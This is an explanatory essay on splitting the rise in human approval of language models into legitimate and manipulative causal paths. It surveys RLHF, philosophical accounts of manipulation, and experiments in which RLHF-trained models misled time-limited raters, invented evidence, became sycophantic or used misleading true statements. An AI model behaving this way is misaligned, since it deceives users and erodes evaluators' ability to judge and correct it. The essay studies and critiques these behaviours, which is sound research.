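# Separating legitimate from manipulative paths by which models raise human approval

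## How models earn approval, and what a causal path is

Developers judge language models partly by asking people whether they approve of the models' answers. If approval rises when a new model replaces an old one, some of the rise may come from better answers, and some from answers that persuade, flatter or look more impressive than they are. Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of one thing on another among the paths that produce it. Here, it would divide the rise in approval among its sources.

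A *rater* is the person whose approval is measured, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The *approval gain* is the rise in the share of answers that raters approve when one model replaces another. *Task quality* is how well an answer does the job by a standard independent of the rater's verdict, such as correctness. *Presentation* is everything else in the answer, including its length, tone, confidence, formatting and praise.

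### From ratings to a trained model

Approval matters so much because developers also train models to obtain it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, because a raw model only continues the text it receives. They then collect people's preferences among answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

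In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors as labellers, chosen through a screening test. The first step used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the second used 33,000 prompts for which the contractors had ranked outputs. The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size. The paper describes the result only as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers.

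The reward model usually rests on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model produces a single number r(x, y). The predicted probability that a rater prefers y to a rival answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. It does not take the raters' reasons into account. If one rater picks an answer because it is correct and another picks it because it sounds confident, both choices produce the same data point and raise the answer's score.

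Lambert describes RLHF as now just one component of this stage of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, supplies the score. AI models now supply many of the preference labels too, though leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. Where no automatic check exists, training still has to rely on some judgement of what people will approve of.

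### Annotators and users

Annotators follow written instructions, often on prompts someone else wrote, and typically choose between two or more answers. Users rate answers to their own questions without instructions, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by picking one of two replies. Companies use both sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and in April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

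Neither kind of rating measures correctness. Lambert points out that annotators only choose the best of the answers they are shown, and all of those may be wrong. Annotators also favour long answers and certain formatting, and they can give too much weight to an answer's opening words. Users know what they wanted, but they may be less able to tell whether they got it, since people often ask a model about things they cannot check themselves.

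*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The first is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. The second is approval in the sense used here, meaning the verdict of human evaluators, who have limited time and take shortcuts. The third is the score that training optimises, which is an automatic imitation of those human verdicts.

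### A gain of 22 points

Suppose a developer randomly assigns each of a large set of questions to either an old model or a new one. The developer knows the correct answers, but the raters do not. Raters approve 60% of the old model's answers and 82% of the new model's. The old model is correct 50% of the time and the new model 60%. How much of the 22-point approval gain is due to better answers?

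A ten-point rise in correctness does not necessarily account for ten points of the 22-point gain in approval. It would if each additional correct answer brought exactly one additional approval, but there is no reason to expect this of real raters. Suppose raters cannot tell right from wrong and approve 60% of correct and incorrect answers alike. If the model gives ten more correct answers in every hundred and nothing else changes, their approval stays at 60%. Now suppose more discerning raters approve every correct answer and one in five of the wrong ones. They also approve 60% of the old model's answers (all 50 correct ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones), but the same ten extra correct answers raise their approval to 68%. A developer looking at the 60% could not tell which set of raters had produced it, and so could not tell whether the extra correct answers would add eight points or none.

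Of every hundred answers from the new model, 60 are correct, so raters must have approved at least 22 wrong ones. For the old model, the minimum is 10. These counts don't show why raters approved the wrong answers. The new model's mistakes might be better disguised, or they might be smaller ones that a reasonable person would forgive.

The example is invented, but Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their experiments. RLHF raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3 points while barely changing how often the programs were correct.

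A reward model trained on these ratings will reward whatever earned approval, and the next round of training will produce more of it. This is a problem if the gain in approval came mostly from a confident tone rather than correctness, because the next model will sound even more confident. Lambert says that in such *over-optimisation*, the reward model's score usually keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

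Companies also use approval to decide which model to release. Before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company launched it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The company later said that launching had been the wrong call. The test may well have measured approval accurately, but it could not show why users approved.

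### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a possible direct effect of one variable on another, with no loops. Four nodes in a row are enough for the example:

choice of model → answer → rater's belief about the answer → approval

Replacing the model changes the text of the answer. The text changes what the rater believes about the answer, such as whether it is correct or was written with care, and that belief changes whether the rater approves. A *causal path* is a sequence of arrows that all point from cause to effect, such as model → answer → belief → approval. The answer and the belief are *mediators* because the choice of model changes them and they change approval.

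Leaving an arrow out of a graph is a stronger assumption than including one. This graph has no direct arrow from the choice of model to approval, so it assumes that the model can affect the rater only through the text it writes. That is plausible if raters do not know which model wrote the text, a precaution that Wen and colleagues took. It would be false if raters saw a brand name they admired. Response speed could also make it false, since Lambert notes that users may think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

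An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of letting it take its usual course. The difference matters whenever another variable influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and would also be more likely to find work without the programme, so anyone who simply compares people who enrolled with people who did not will mistake some of the effect of motivation for an effect of the training. Motivation is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome. The same problem would arise if a company let its users choose between the old model and the new one, because enthusiasts might choose the new model and also give a thumbs-up more readily. Assigning models at random removes every arrow into the choice of model, so enthusiasts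 are spread evenly across both.

### Potential outcomes, and what an experiment can settle

Statisticians also express these ideas using *potential outcomes*. For each pairing of a rater with a question, let Y(new) be 1 if the rater would approve the new model's answer and 0 if not, and define Y(old) the same way for the old model's answer. The new model's effect on that verdict is Y(new) − Y(old), which nobody can observe because the rater sees only one of the two answers. An experiment can estimate the average effect over many pairings, written E[Y(new) − Y(old)], where E stands for the average. In the running example, it is 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22.

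A rise in average approval from 60% to 82% is consistent with very different numbers of changed verdicts. Of every hundred pairings, perhaps 22 moved from rejection to approval and none moved the other way. Or perhaps all 40 raters who would have rejected the old answer approve the new one, while 18 who would have approved the old answer reject the new one. The share of would-be rejecters whom the new model wins over, which Wang and colleagues call the persuasion rate, could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Even a perfect randomised experiment on these two models would not narrow that range without further assumptions.

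*Identification* means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from obtainable data under stated assumptions. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) sets out three assumptions needed to identify an average effect, and each has a concrete meaning for ratings.

- *Consistency*: the verdict a rater gives after receiving the new model's answer is the potential outcome Y(new). "The new model" therefore has to mean one definite thing. OpenAI first softened its April update by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and only then restored the old version. A study that lumped those days together would be averaging over different treatments.
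- *Positivity*: every relevant kind of question has some chance of going to either model. If a product sends all its hard questions to the new model, the data contain no comparison for hard questions.
- *Exchangeability*: the raters and questions assigned to each model are alike in whatever else could affect approval. Random assignment secures this, apart from chance imbalances. Without it, analysts have to measure the confounders, compare the two models among raters and questions that match on them, and average the results. They can never be sure that they have measured them all.

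Wang and colleagues add that one unit's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Ratings can break this condition because a person who labels many answers in a row may change their standards. For example, they may rate a plain answer lower after reading twenty polished ones.

In the running example, the developer assigned questions to models at random, so the 22 points are an effect of changing the model. Randomisation removes the arrows into the choice of model, but other factors can still influence the later nodes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a case in which this matters. Medical experts ask specialised questions, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also happen to like such answers. Expertise then influences both the answer and the approval, and anyone who uses these ratings to learn how much people value jargon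 will overestimate its appeal to non-experts. Assigning models at random does not prevent this error. Giving raters prompts they did not write would help, which is one advantage of collecting data from annotators rather than users.

The four-node graph also has only one path, so it cannot separate the effect of better answers from other effects on approval. That requires splitting the answer node into task quality and presentation, each with its own arrows from the choice of model and towards the rater's belief. The split may still not be enough, because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, no quantity of ratings can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If every correct answer were long and every wrong answer short, a developer could not learn whether raters were responding to correctness or length. Where the features do vary separately, dividing their effects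 requires the definitions of direct and indirect effects that are used later to solve the running example. It also requires deciding which paths count as legitimate, because an arrow shows only that one thing changes another, and clear organisation, which counts as presentation, can give a rater a good reason to approve.

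## What makes a path to approval legitimate or manipulative

A *legitimate path* is a causal route to approval that gives the rater good reason to approve. A *manipulative path* is one that leads to approval whether or not the rater has good reason. The path is legitimate if a rater approves a program because she ran it and it worked, but manipulative if she approves it because the model called her a brilliant engineer. Most features of real answers are harder to classify because people disagree about what counts as a good reason.

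Researchers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines *persuasion* as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. *Manipulation* bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason. The study treats *deception*, deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. It is hard to say whether a language model does anything deliberately, so a survey of AI deception by Park, Goldstein and colleagues drops that condition and defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth.

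These definitions cover the clear cases. For less clear ones, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says current frameworks cannot yet reliably distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

The same paper (2026) points out that the influence need not start with the model, since advertisers, developers and platform operators can shape what an AI system tells its users. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, surveys many competing accounts and finds counterexamples or open problems for each.

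### Influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning

One account treats manipulation as the opposite of rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people considerations to weigh, so manipulation must influence them without their weighing anything. The standard example is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without knowing why. On this account, a path to approval is manipulative if it bypasses the rater's deliberation, as when a rater prefers a long answer because it feels more authoritative.

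"Bypass" can be read too strictly or too loosely. Read strictly, it excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do deliberate. But if it covers any influence other than argument, Noggle notes, then dressing well for an interview is manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony. People often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and we don't usually think the source has manipulated them.

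Another version says that manipulation subverts a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters for ratings because a rater can approve a good answer on bad grounds. Noggle objects that "reasons" could mean either those that the rater's own evidence supports or those that would move someone who knew all the facts.

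### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. People can only assess, accept or resist an influence they notice, so a hidden one takes away some of their control over the decision. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar view by elimination. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not, which leaves manipulation for influence they do not know about. Work on chatbots still relies on this idea. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

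But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's example is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still like the house more. In the same way, a rater may know that chatbots flatter people and still enjoy the flattery enough to click thumbs-up.

The account also classes some harmless influences as manipulative. Few raters could say how paragraph breaks affected their verdict, for example. What the account rules out depends heavily on what has to be hidden, which could be the aim, the psychological mechanism or the fact that a machine wrote the text. Awareness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking them whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

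### Influence the rater would reject

Another test is whether people would still accept an influence if they fully understood how it worked, on the reasoning that such an influence respects them. The AI company Anthropic uses a version of this test in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If Claude expects that someone would be upset to learn how it was influencing them, Anthropic considers that a red flag for manipulation.

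Researchers could run this test by telling raters what had raised their ratings and asking whether they wanted to change them. The test also allows for differences in taste, since one person may welcome encouragement that another finds cloying. The drawback is that the share of an approval gain that counts as manipulative then depends on who the raters are.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes the premise that an autonomous person would reject manipulation. She argues that courtship involves much behaviour that people could fairly call manipulative, and that many would not want to do without it. Influence may also cause people to accept it. Klenk imagines an AI system that changes its users' views on what counts as manipulation, so that they regard its covert methods as legitimate. Such a system would pass a test based on users' acceptance because it had manipulated them.

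### Incentive and intent

The remaining account concerns the influencer. On this view, manipulation differs from an accidental effect because the influencer uses the other person's mind as a means to a goal. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways of meeting this condition. A system has an *incentive* to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. It has an *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, without other constraints, probably gives models an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation.

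In a causal graph, a system has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action to its reward through that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) bases its notion of intention on this test and examines how to keep agents from exploiting "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. By this test, a model that learns from ratings always has an incentive to control the rater's belief, because its answers affect approval through that belief. Useful systems also have an incentive to control beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe.

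Intent is a narrower condition, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it. The leading definitions require knowing a system's goals and how it represents the world, and nobody can read either directly from a language model.

Klenk tries to define manipulation without relying on intent. He considers influence manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons. He describes website software that tests several designs and automatically installs the one that sells most. The winning design may trick customers even though the owner never meant to. To detect this indifference to reasons, he suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

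He admits that all generative AI may be manipulative on this account. Reward models' scores don't reflect why raters chose an answer, so training on them is indifferent to reasons even when it happens to favour correct answers.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly but supports the answer with a study that does not exist. The rater reasons sensibly from the study to the answer, so the model has not bypassed her reasoning. But she approves for a bad reason, which is manipulation on Renzo's account, and she would probably object if she found out. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbot conversations, includes such fabrication among its 15 manipulation strategies. A test based on harm might classify the case differently, because a correct answer may harm nobody. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative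 techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The invented study may also have made no difference. If the rater would have approved anyway, the text contains a manipulative tactic that earned no approval. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds, so counting suspicious phrases cannot show how much approval they produced.

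A clear explanation of a wrong answer can help an expert find the faulty step and reject the answer, but a novice may find the mistake more convincing because the explanation reads smoothly. The explanation is not deception in the usual sense if the model simply made a mistake, because deception requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false.

When praise is deserved, a single reply isn't enough to tell an honest model from a sycophantic one. If someone asks whether an excellent essay is ready to submit, both models would praise it. Praise is the correct answer here, so it is part of task quality. The models would differ only in what they said about a bad essay. Praise for the user's intelligence in the middle of a bug fix is easier to judge. Anthropic allows Claude to appeal to emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant, and this praise would be irrelevant even if it were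 true.

Formatting can help people read, but it can also make weak content look strong. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf notice that a step is missing, but numbering can also make three vague suggestions look like a plan. The rater may not consciously notice the numbers in either case, so an account based on conscious deliberation would not distinguish between the two.

True facts can mislead when someone selects them for that purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who tries to keep someone from flying by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Selection alone cannot be the problem, because every answer leaves something out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2008 survey of lying and deceiving, philosophers disagree about whether deception has to create a false belief or can consist in preventing a true one. Anthropic rules out selective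 emphasis that creates a false impression but permits compassionate framing. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A reasonable test is whether the omitted facts would change the person's view of the question they asked.

Finally, a user may ask for a friendly tone and give a thumbs-up partly because she got one. That influence is open and welcome. If she wants to talk about a bad day, warmth is arguably part of the task. But if she asks about her taxes, the same warmth may also make her more confident that the figures are right. It then raises her approval in two ways, only one of which she agreed to. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that many interactions contain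 both rational and manipulative persuasion.

### Why both kinds of path run through belief

Quality affects a rater's verdict only if she comes to believe that the answer is good. If a program works but she thinks it doesn't, she will reject it. Flattery also wins approval by changing what she believes, so an analyst can't call an influence manipulative just because it worked by changing her beliefs. This also makes the effects of good work and flattery hard to estimate separately.

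Defining manipulation as causing false beliefs would exclude the case of the rater who trusted the invented study, because the rater's resulting belief about the answer was true. It could also wrongly include the case of the novice who came to a false belief by following a clear but mistaken explanation, since the model may only have made an honest error.

A better test of legitimacy is whether the feature that changed the belief tracks the quality the belief is about. Klenk argues that it is rational to use a mental shortcut, such as recognising a name, when the cue correlates with what one is trying to judge. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of every hundred answers, 40 are right and sound confident, while 10 are wrong and sound confident. A confident answer is therefore right 80% of the time, so a rater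 has good reason to trust the tone.

Now suppose further training makes the model sound confident in every answer without making it more accurate. A confident answer is now right only 50% of the time. The rater responds to confidence as before, and the causal graph has the same arrows. But the path from tone to approval has become manipulative, because it now raises her approval whether or not she has good reason to approve.

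Even this test leaves open whether a good reason to approve depends on the rater's evidence or on the facts. If she used the earlier version for months, her experience still gives her a good reason to trust the tone and approve, even though the facts don't support it.

Whether a path is legitimate also depends on the task. Numbered steps may track quality in assembly instructions but be irrelevant in a poem. No list of manipulative features can hold for every model and every question, because how closely a feature tracks quality varies with the task and the model's answers.

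### One approval gain, several splits

Suppose a new model has an approval gain of 20 points over an old one, and researchers have somehow measured where all of it came from. More correct answers added 8 points, clearer layout added 5, a warm tone that users had requested added 4, and invented citations added 3. In this example the contributions simply add up, though real ones may not.

Suppose also that raters consciously weighed the content and the citations but did not notice the effect of the layout, and that they would object only to the invented citations. All four features raised the model's score in training, and nobody has evidence that the model planned any of them. The table shows how many of the 20 points would count as manipulative under each account.

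| Manipulation is influence that... | What it includes here | Points |
|---|---|---|
| bypasses conscious deliberation | layout, warmth | 9 |
| is hidden from the rater | layout, citations | 8 |
| the rater would reject on learning of it | citations | 3 |
| the system had an incentive to exert | everything | 20 |
| the system intended to exert | nothing | 0 |

The definition based on good reasons also gives more than one answer, depending on what the raters were asked to judge. If they were asked whether they liked the reply, the warmth they had requested was a good reason to approve, and only the 3 points from invented citations are manipulative. If they were asked whether the answer was correct, warmth was not a good reason, and the manipulative total rises to 7.

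More data would not settle these disagreements, because every row of the table uses the same measurements. Experiments can show whether a clear layout helps raters catch mistakes, or whether raters object once they know what swayed them. They cannot show whether a path's legitimacy should depend on raters' awareness, their objections or the system's incentives, or what raters' approval should certify.

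Some splits are still easier to defend than others. The incentive account can't help to divide a gain if it counts correct answers as manipulation, and an account that treats invented citations as legitimate because raters thought about them leaves out something important. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. A developer could follow her advice by publishing the 8, 5, 4 and 3 points separately, so that readers could apply their own definition. A developer who wants to publish a single manipulative share should choose the definition before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick the definition that made its model look best, since the same data could yield a share of 45%, 15% or 0%.

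## The gap between approval and correctness

A developer who cannot tell how much layout, warmth or invented citations each contributed to approval can still make a cruder comparison, using how often raters approve each model's answers and how often those answers are correct. The *approval–correctness gap* is the gain in approval minus the gain in correctness. In the running example, approval rose by 22 points and correctness by ten, so the gap is 12 points.

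The gap is easy to compute, but it merges two kinds of mistake. Let W be the share of all answers that raters approve although they are wrong, and R the share that they reject although they are right. Raters approve all the right answers except R, plus W, so for any one model

approval rate − correctness rate = W − R.

For the old model in the example, this difference is ten points with either set of raters. The discerning ones approve 10 wrong answers in every hundred and reject no right ones, while those who cannot tell right from wrong approve 30 and reject 20. The error rate, W + R, tells them apart, at 10% against 50%. Anyone who knows it can work out both kinds of mistake:

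W = ½ × (error rate + approval rate − correctness rate).

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues measured all of these quantities on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. It had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average).

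The researchers began with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and first trained them to imitate example answers. They then applied reinforcement learning and compared each model before and after. They did this three times, with a different reward signal each time:

- For one reading run, they used a *task-specific* reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question.
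- For the other reading run, they used a *general* reward model, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs by writing about 2.4 simple tests each.

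The programming reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). Correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Each task had 250 questions. Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for accurate judgments and never judged the same question twice.

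| Task and reward signal | Approval gain | Rater error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so the approval–correctness gap was almost as large as the approval gain. If correctness is treated as exactly constant, the formula for W implies that, out of every hundred programs, raters approved about 14 more wrong ones after training, which accounts for the whole gain. In the general reading run, they approved about eight more wrong answers out of every hundred.

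The task-specific reading run had the smallest gap, only six points, because two kinds of rater error partly cancelled. Raters approved about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and rejected about five more right ones. A developer who looked only at the gap would have ranked this run as the mildest of the three, although it added more wrong approvals than the general run and raised the raters' error rate the most.

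For the last column of the table, Wen and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same questions and compared approval only on those that both got wrong. Extra correct answers therefore cannot explain a rise in approval in that column, but the wrong answers may still differ in how wrong they are. In one pair of faulty programs, the later one passed 44.7% of the official tests and the earlier one 34.2%, so raters had some reason to prefer the later one. In another pair, the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the earlier one, yet it passed every test that the rater wrote.

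Raters made more errors with the later models even though they were no less careful. In the reading tasks, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in errors was also widespread. Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific reading run, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, though that last figure represents only nine of ten programmers.

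### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself, which meant making the right choice in the reading task or writing a program that passed all the official tests. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers rose far less than in the main runs. They concluded that the flawed rewards had taught the models to exploit raters' weaknesses.

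The programming half of the control supports that conclusion well, since raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The reading half is harder to interpret. The reward did not encourage good explanations, and the model's arguments became so unconvincing that raters often chose "not sure", which counted as withholding approval. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) found a similar side effect in school mathematics, where training only for correct answers could make a model's solutions harder to check. Raters in the reading control may have approved fewer wrong answers partly because they found all answers less persuasive, including the right ones.

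### The missing story

Wen and colleagues presented their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and later work took the result as evidence about RLHF in general. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can cause abrupt changes in behaviour, used it as a case study. But the training code had serious problems, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track).

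Their main objection concerns the reading task. During reinforcement learning, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could assess only whether an argument sounded plausible, not whether it was true. The model in training saw little more, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not verify it, but more persuasive arguments could still raise the reward. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

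They then fixed the general reading run. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

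No human rated the repaired run's answers, so it doesn't show that the gap would have closed. Approval might have risen by less than accuracy's 23-point gain, or by more. The critics also tested only one of the three settings and changed several things at once. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story mattered for accuracy. But in that run, reward did not rise while accuracy fell, which had happened with the original code. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have removed part of the original pattern, but the critics lacked the resources for the further runs needed to tell which one did.

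The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long article, so a reward model without the article fairly imitates weak human supervision. They added that training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. On the first point, the critics answered that the paper never mentions the missing text, which a reader would need to know about before treating the setup as standard.

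The critics have the stronger argument about the reading task. Withholding the story from the reward model might be defensible as a way to simulate hurried raters, although the raters in the study did have the story. Withholding most of it from the model being trained does not simulate any human weakness. The reading results show what can happen when a model can improve little except its persuasiveness, but they are a poor guide to how much misleading behaviour ordinary RLHF produces.

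The programming result is more robust. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. They question how strong that incentive is when the feedback comes from annotators.

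Either way, the raters approved many more wrong answers from the later models, and the gap measured that increase correctly. The dispute is over why the models came to write such answers.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

A later human experiment found a similar split between approval and quality on a different task. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B, one on ratings given straight after a conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. An AI judge supplied both sets of ratings, so neither version was trained on human feedback in the strict sense.

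The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. Right after deciding what to buy, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. The researchers scored each decision −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one. Participants who used the first assistant averaged −0.16, and those who used the second averaged 0.43. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed.

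People's immediate approval ratings were not enough to tell an assistant that served them well from one that did not. Comparing the ratings with the outcomes revealed the difference, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because the ratings use a five-point scale and the outcome score is based on prices. The experiment also compared two trained assistants with each other, so we cannot tell from its human data how much either kind of training changed the original model.

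### Which feature won the approval

A large gap shows that raters approved answers for something other than correctness, but not what it was. Wen and colleagues looked for clues by reading answers and raters' comments. In the reading task, the later models invented more convincing evidence, contradicted themselves less and made subtler errors of reasoning. The later faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Any of these changes could have won the extra approvals, and because they arrived together, the totals don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity, with little success.

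*Machine Bullshit* (2025) has the same difficulty. It measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including *weasel words* (vague qualifiers) and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). In a shopping test, all four became more common, while the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. Those ratings may have come from the misleading language or from a friendlier tone that appeared at the same time. Finding out would require changing one feature while keeping the others the same.

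### When a better explanation looks like manipulation

Some legitimate improvements also widen the gap and so count against a model. Suppose a new model is correct as often as the old one but explains its answers more clearly, so that raters recognise more of the correct ones. Approval then rises while correctness stays the same, and the gap grows even though the raters have made fewer mistakes.

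*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. Exactly half the answers were correct in every condition. Participants judged 57.3% of the answers to be correct when they saw no explanation, and 66.0% when a model added an argument in favour of each answer.

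Most of that rise of nearly nine points came from participants accepting more correct answers, although the gap makes all of it look suspect. With an explanation, participants accepted 75.0% of the correct answers, up from 60.9%. Judging from the reported accuracy figures, they also accepted about 58% of the wrong ones, up from about 53%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call *false trust*, fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. Palod and colleagues nevertheless describe such explanations as persuasive rather than informative, because they also made people readier to accept wrong answers. Both descriptions fit the data, since the explanations helped participants on balance but misled them in some cases. A single total cannot show these two effects separately.

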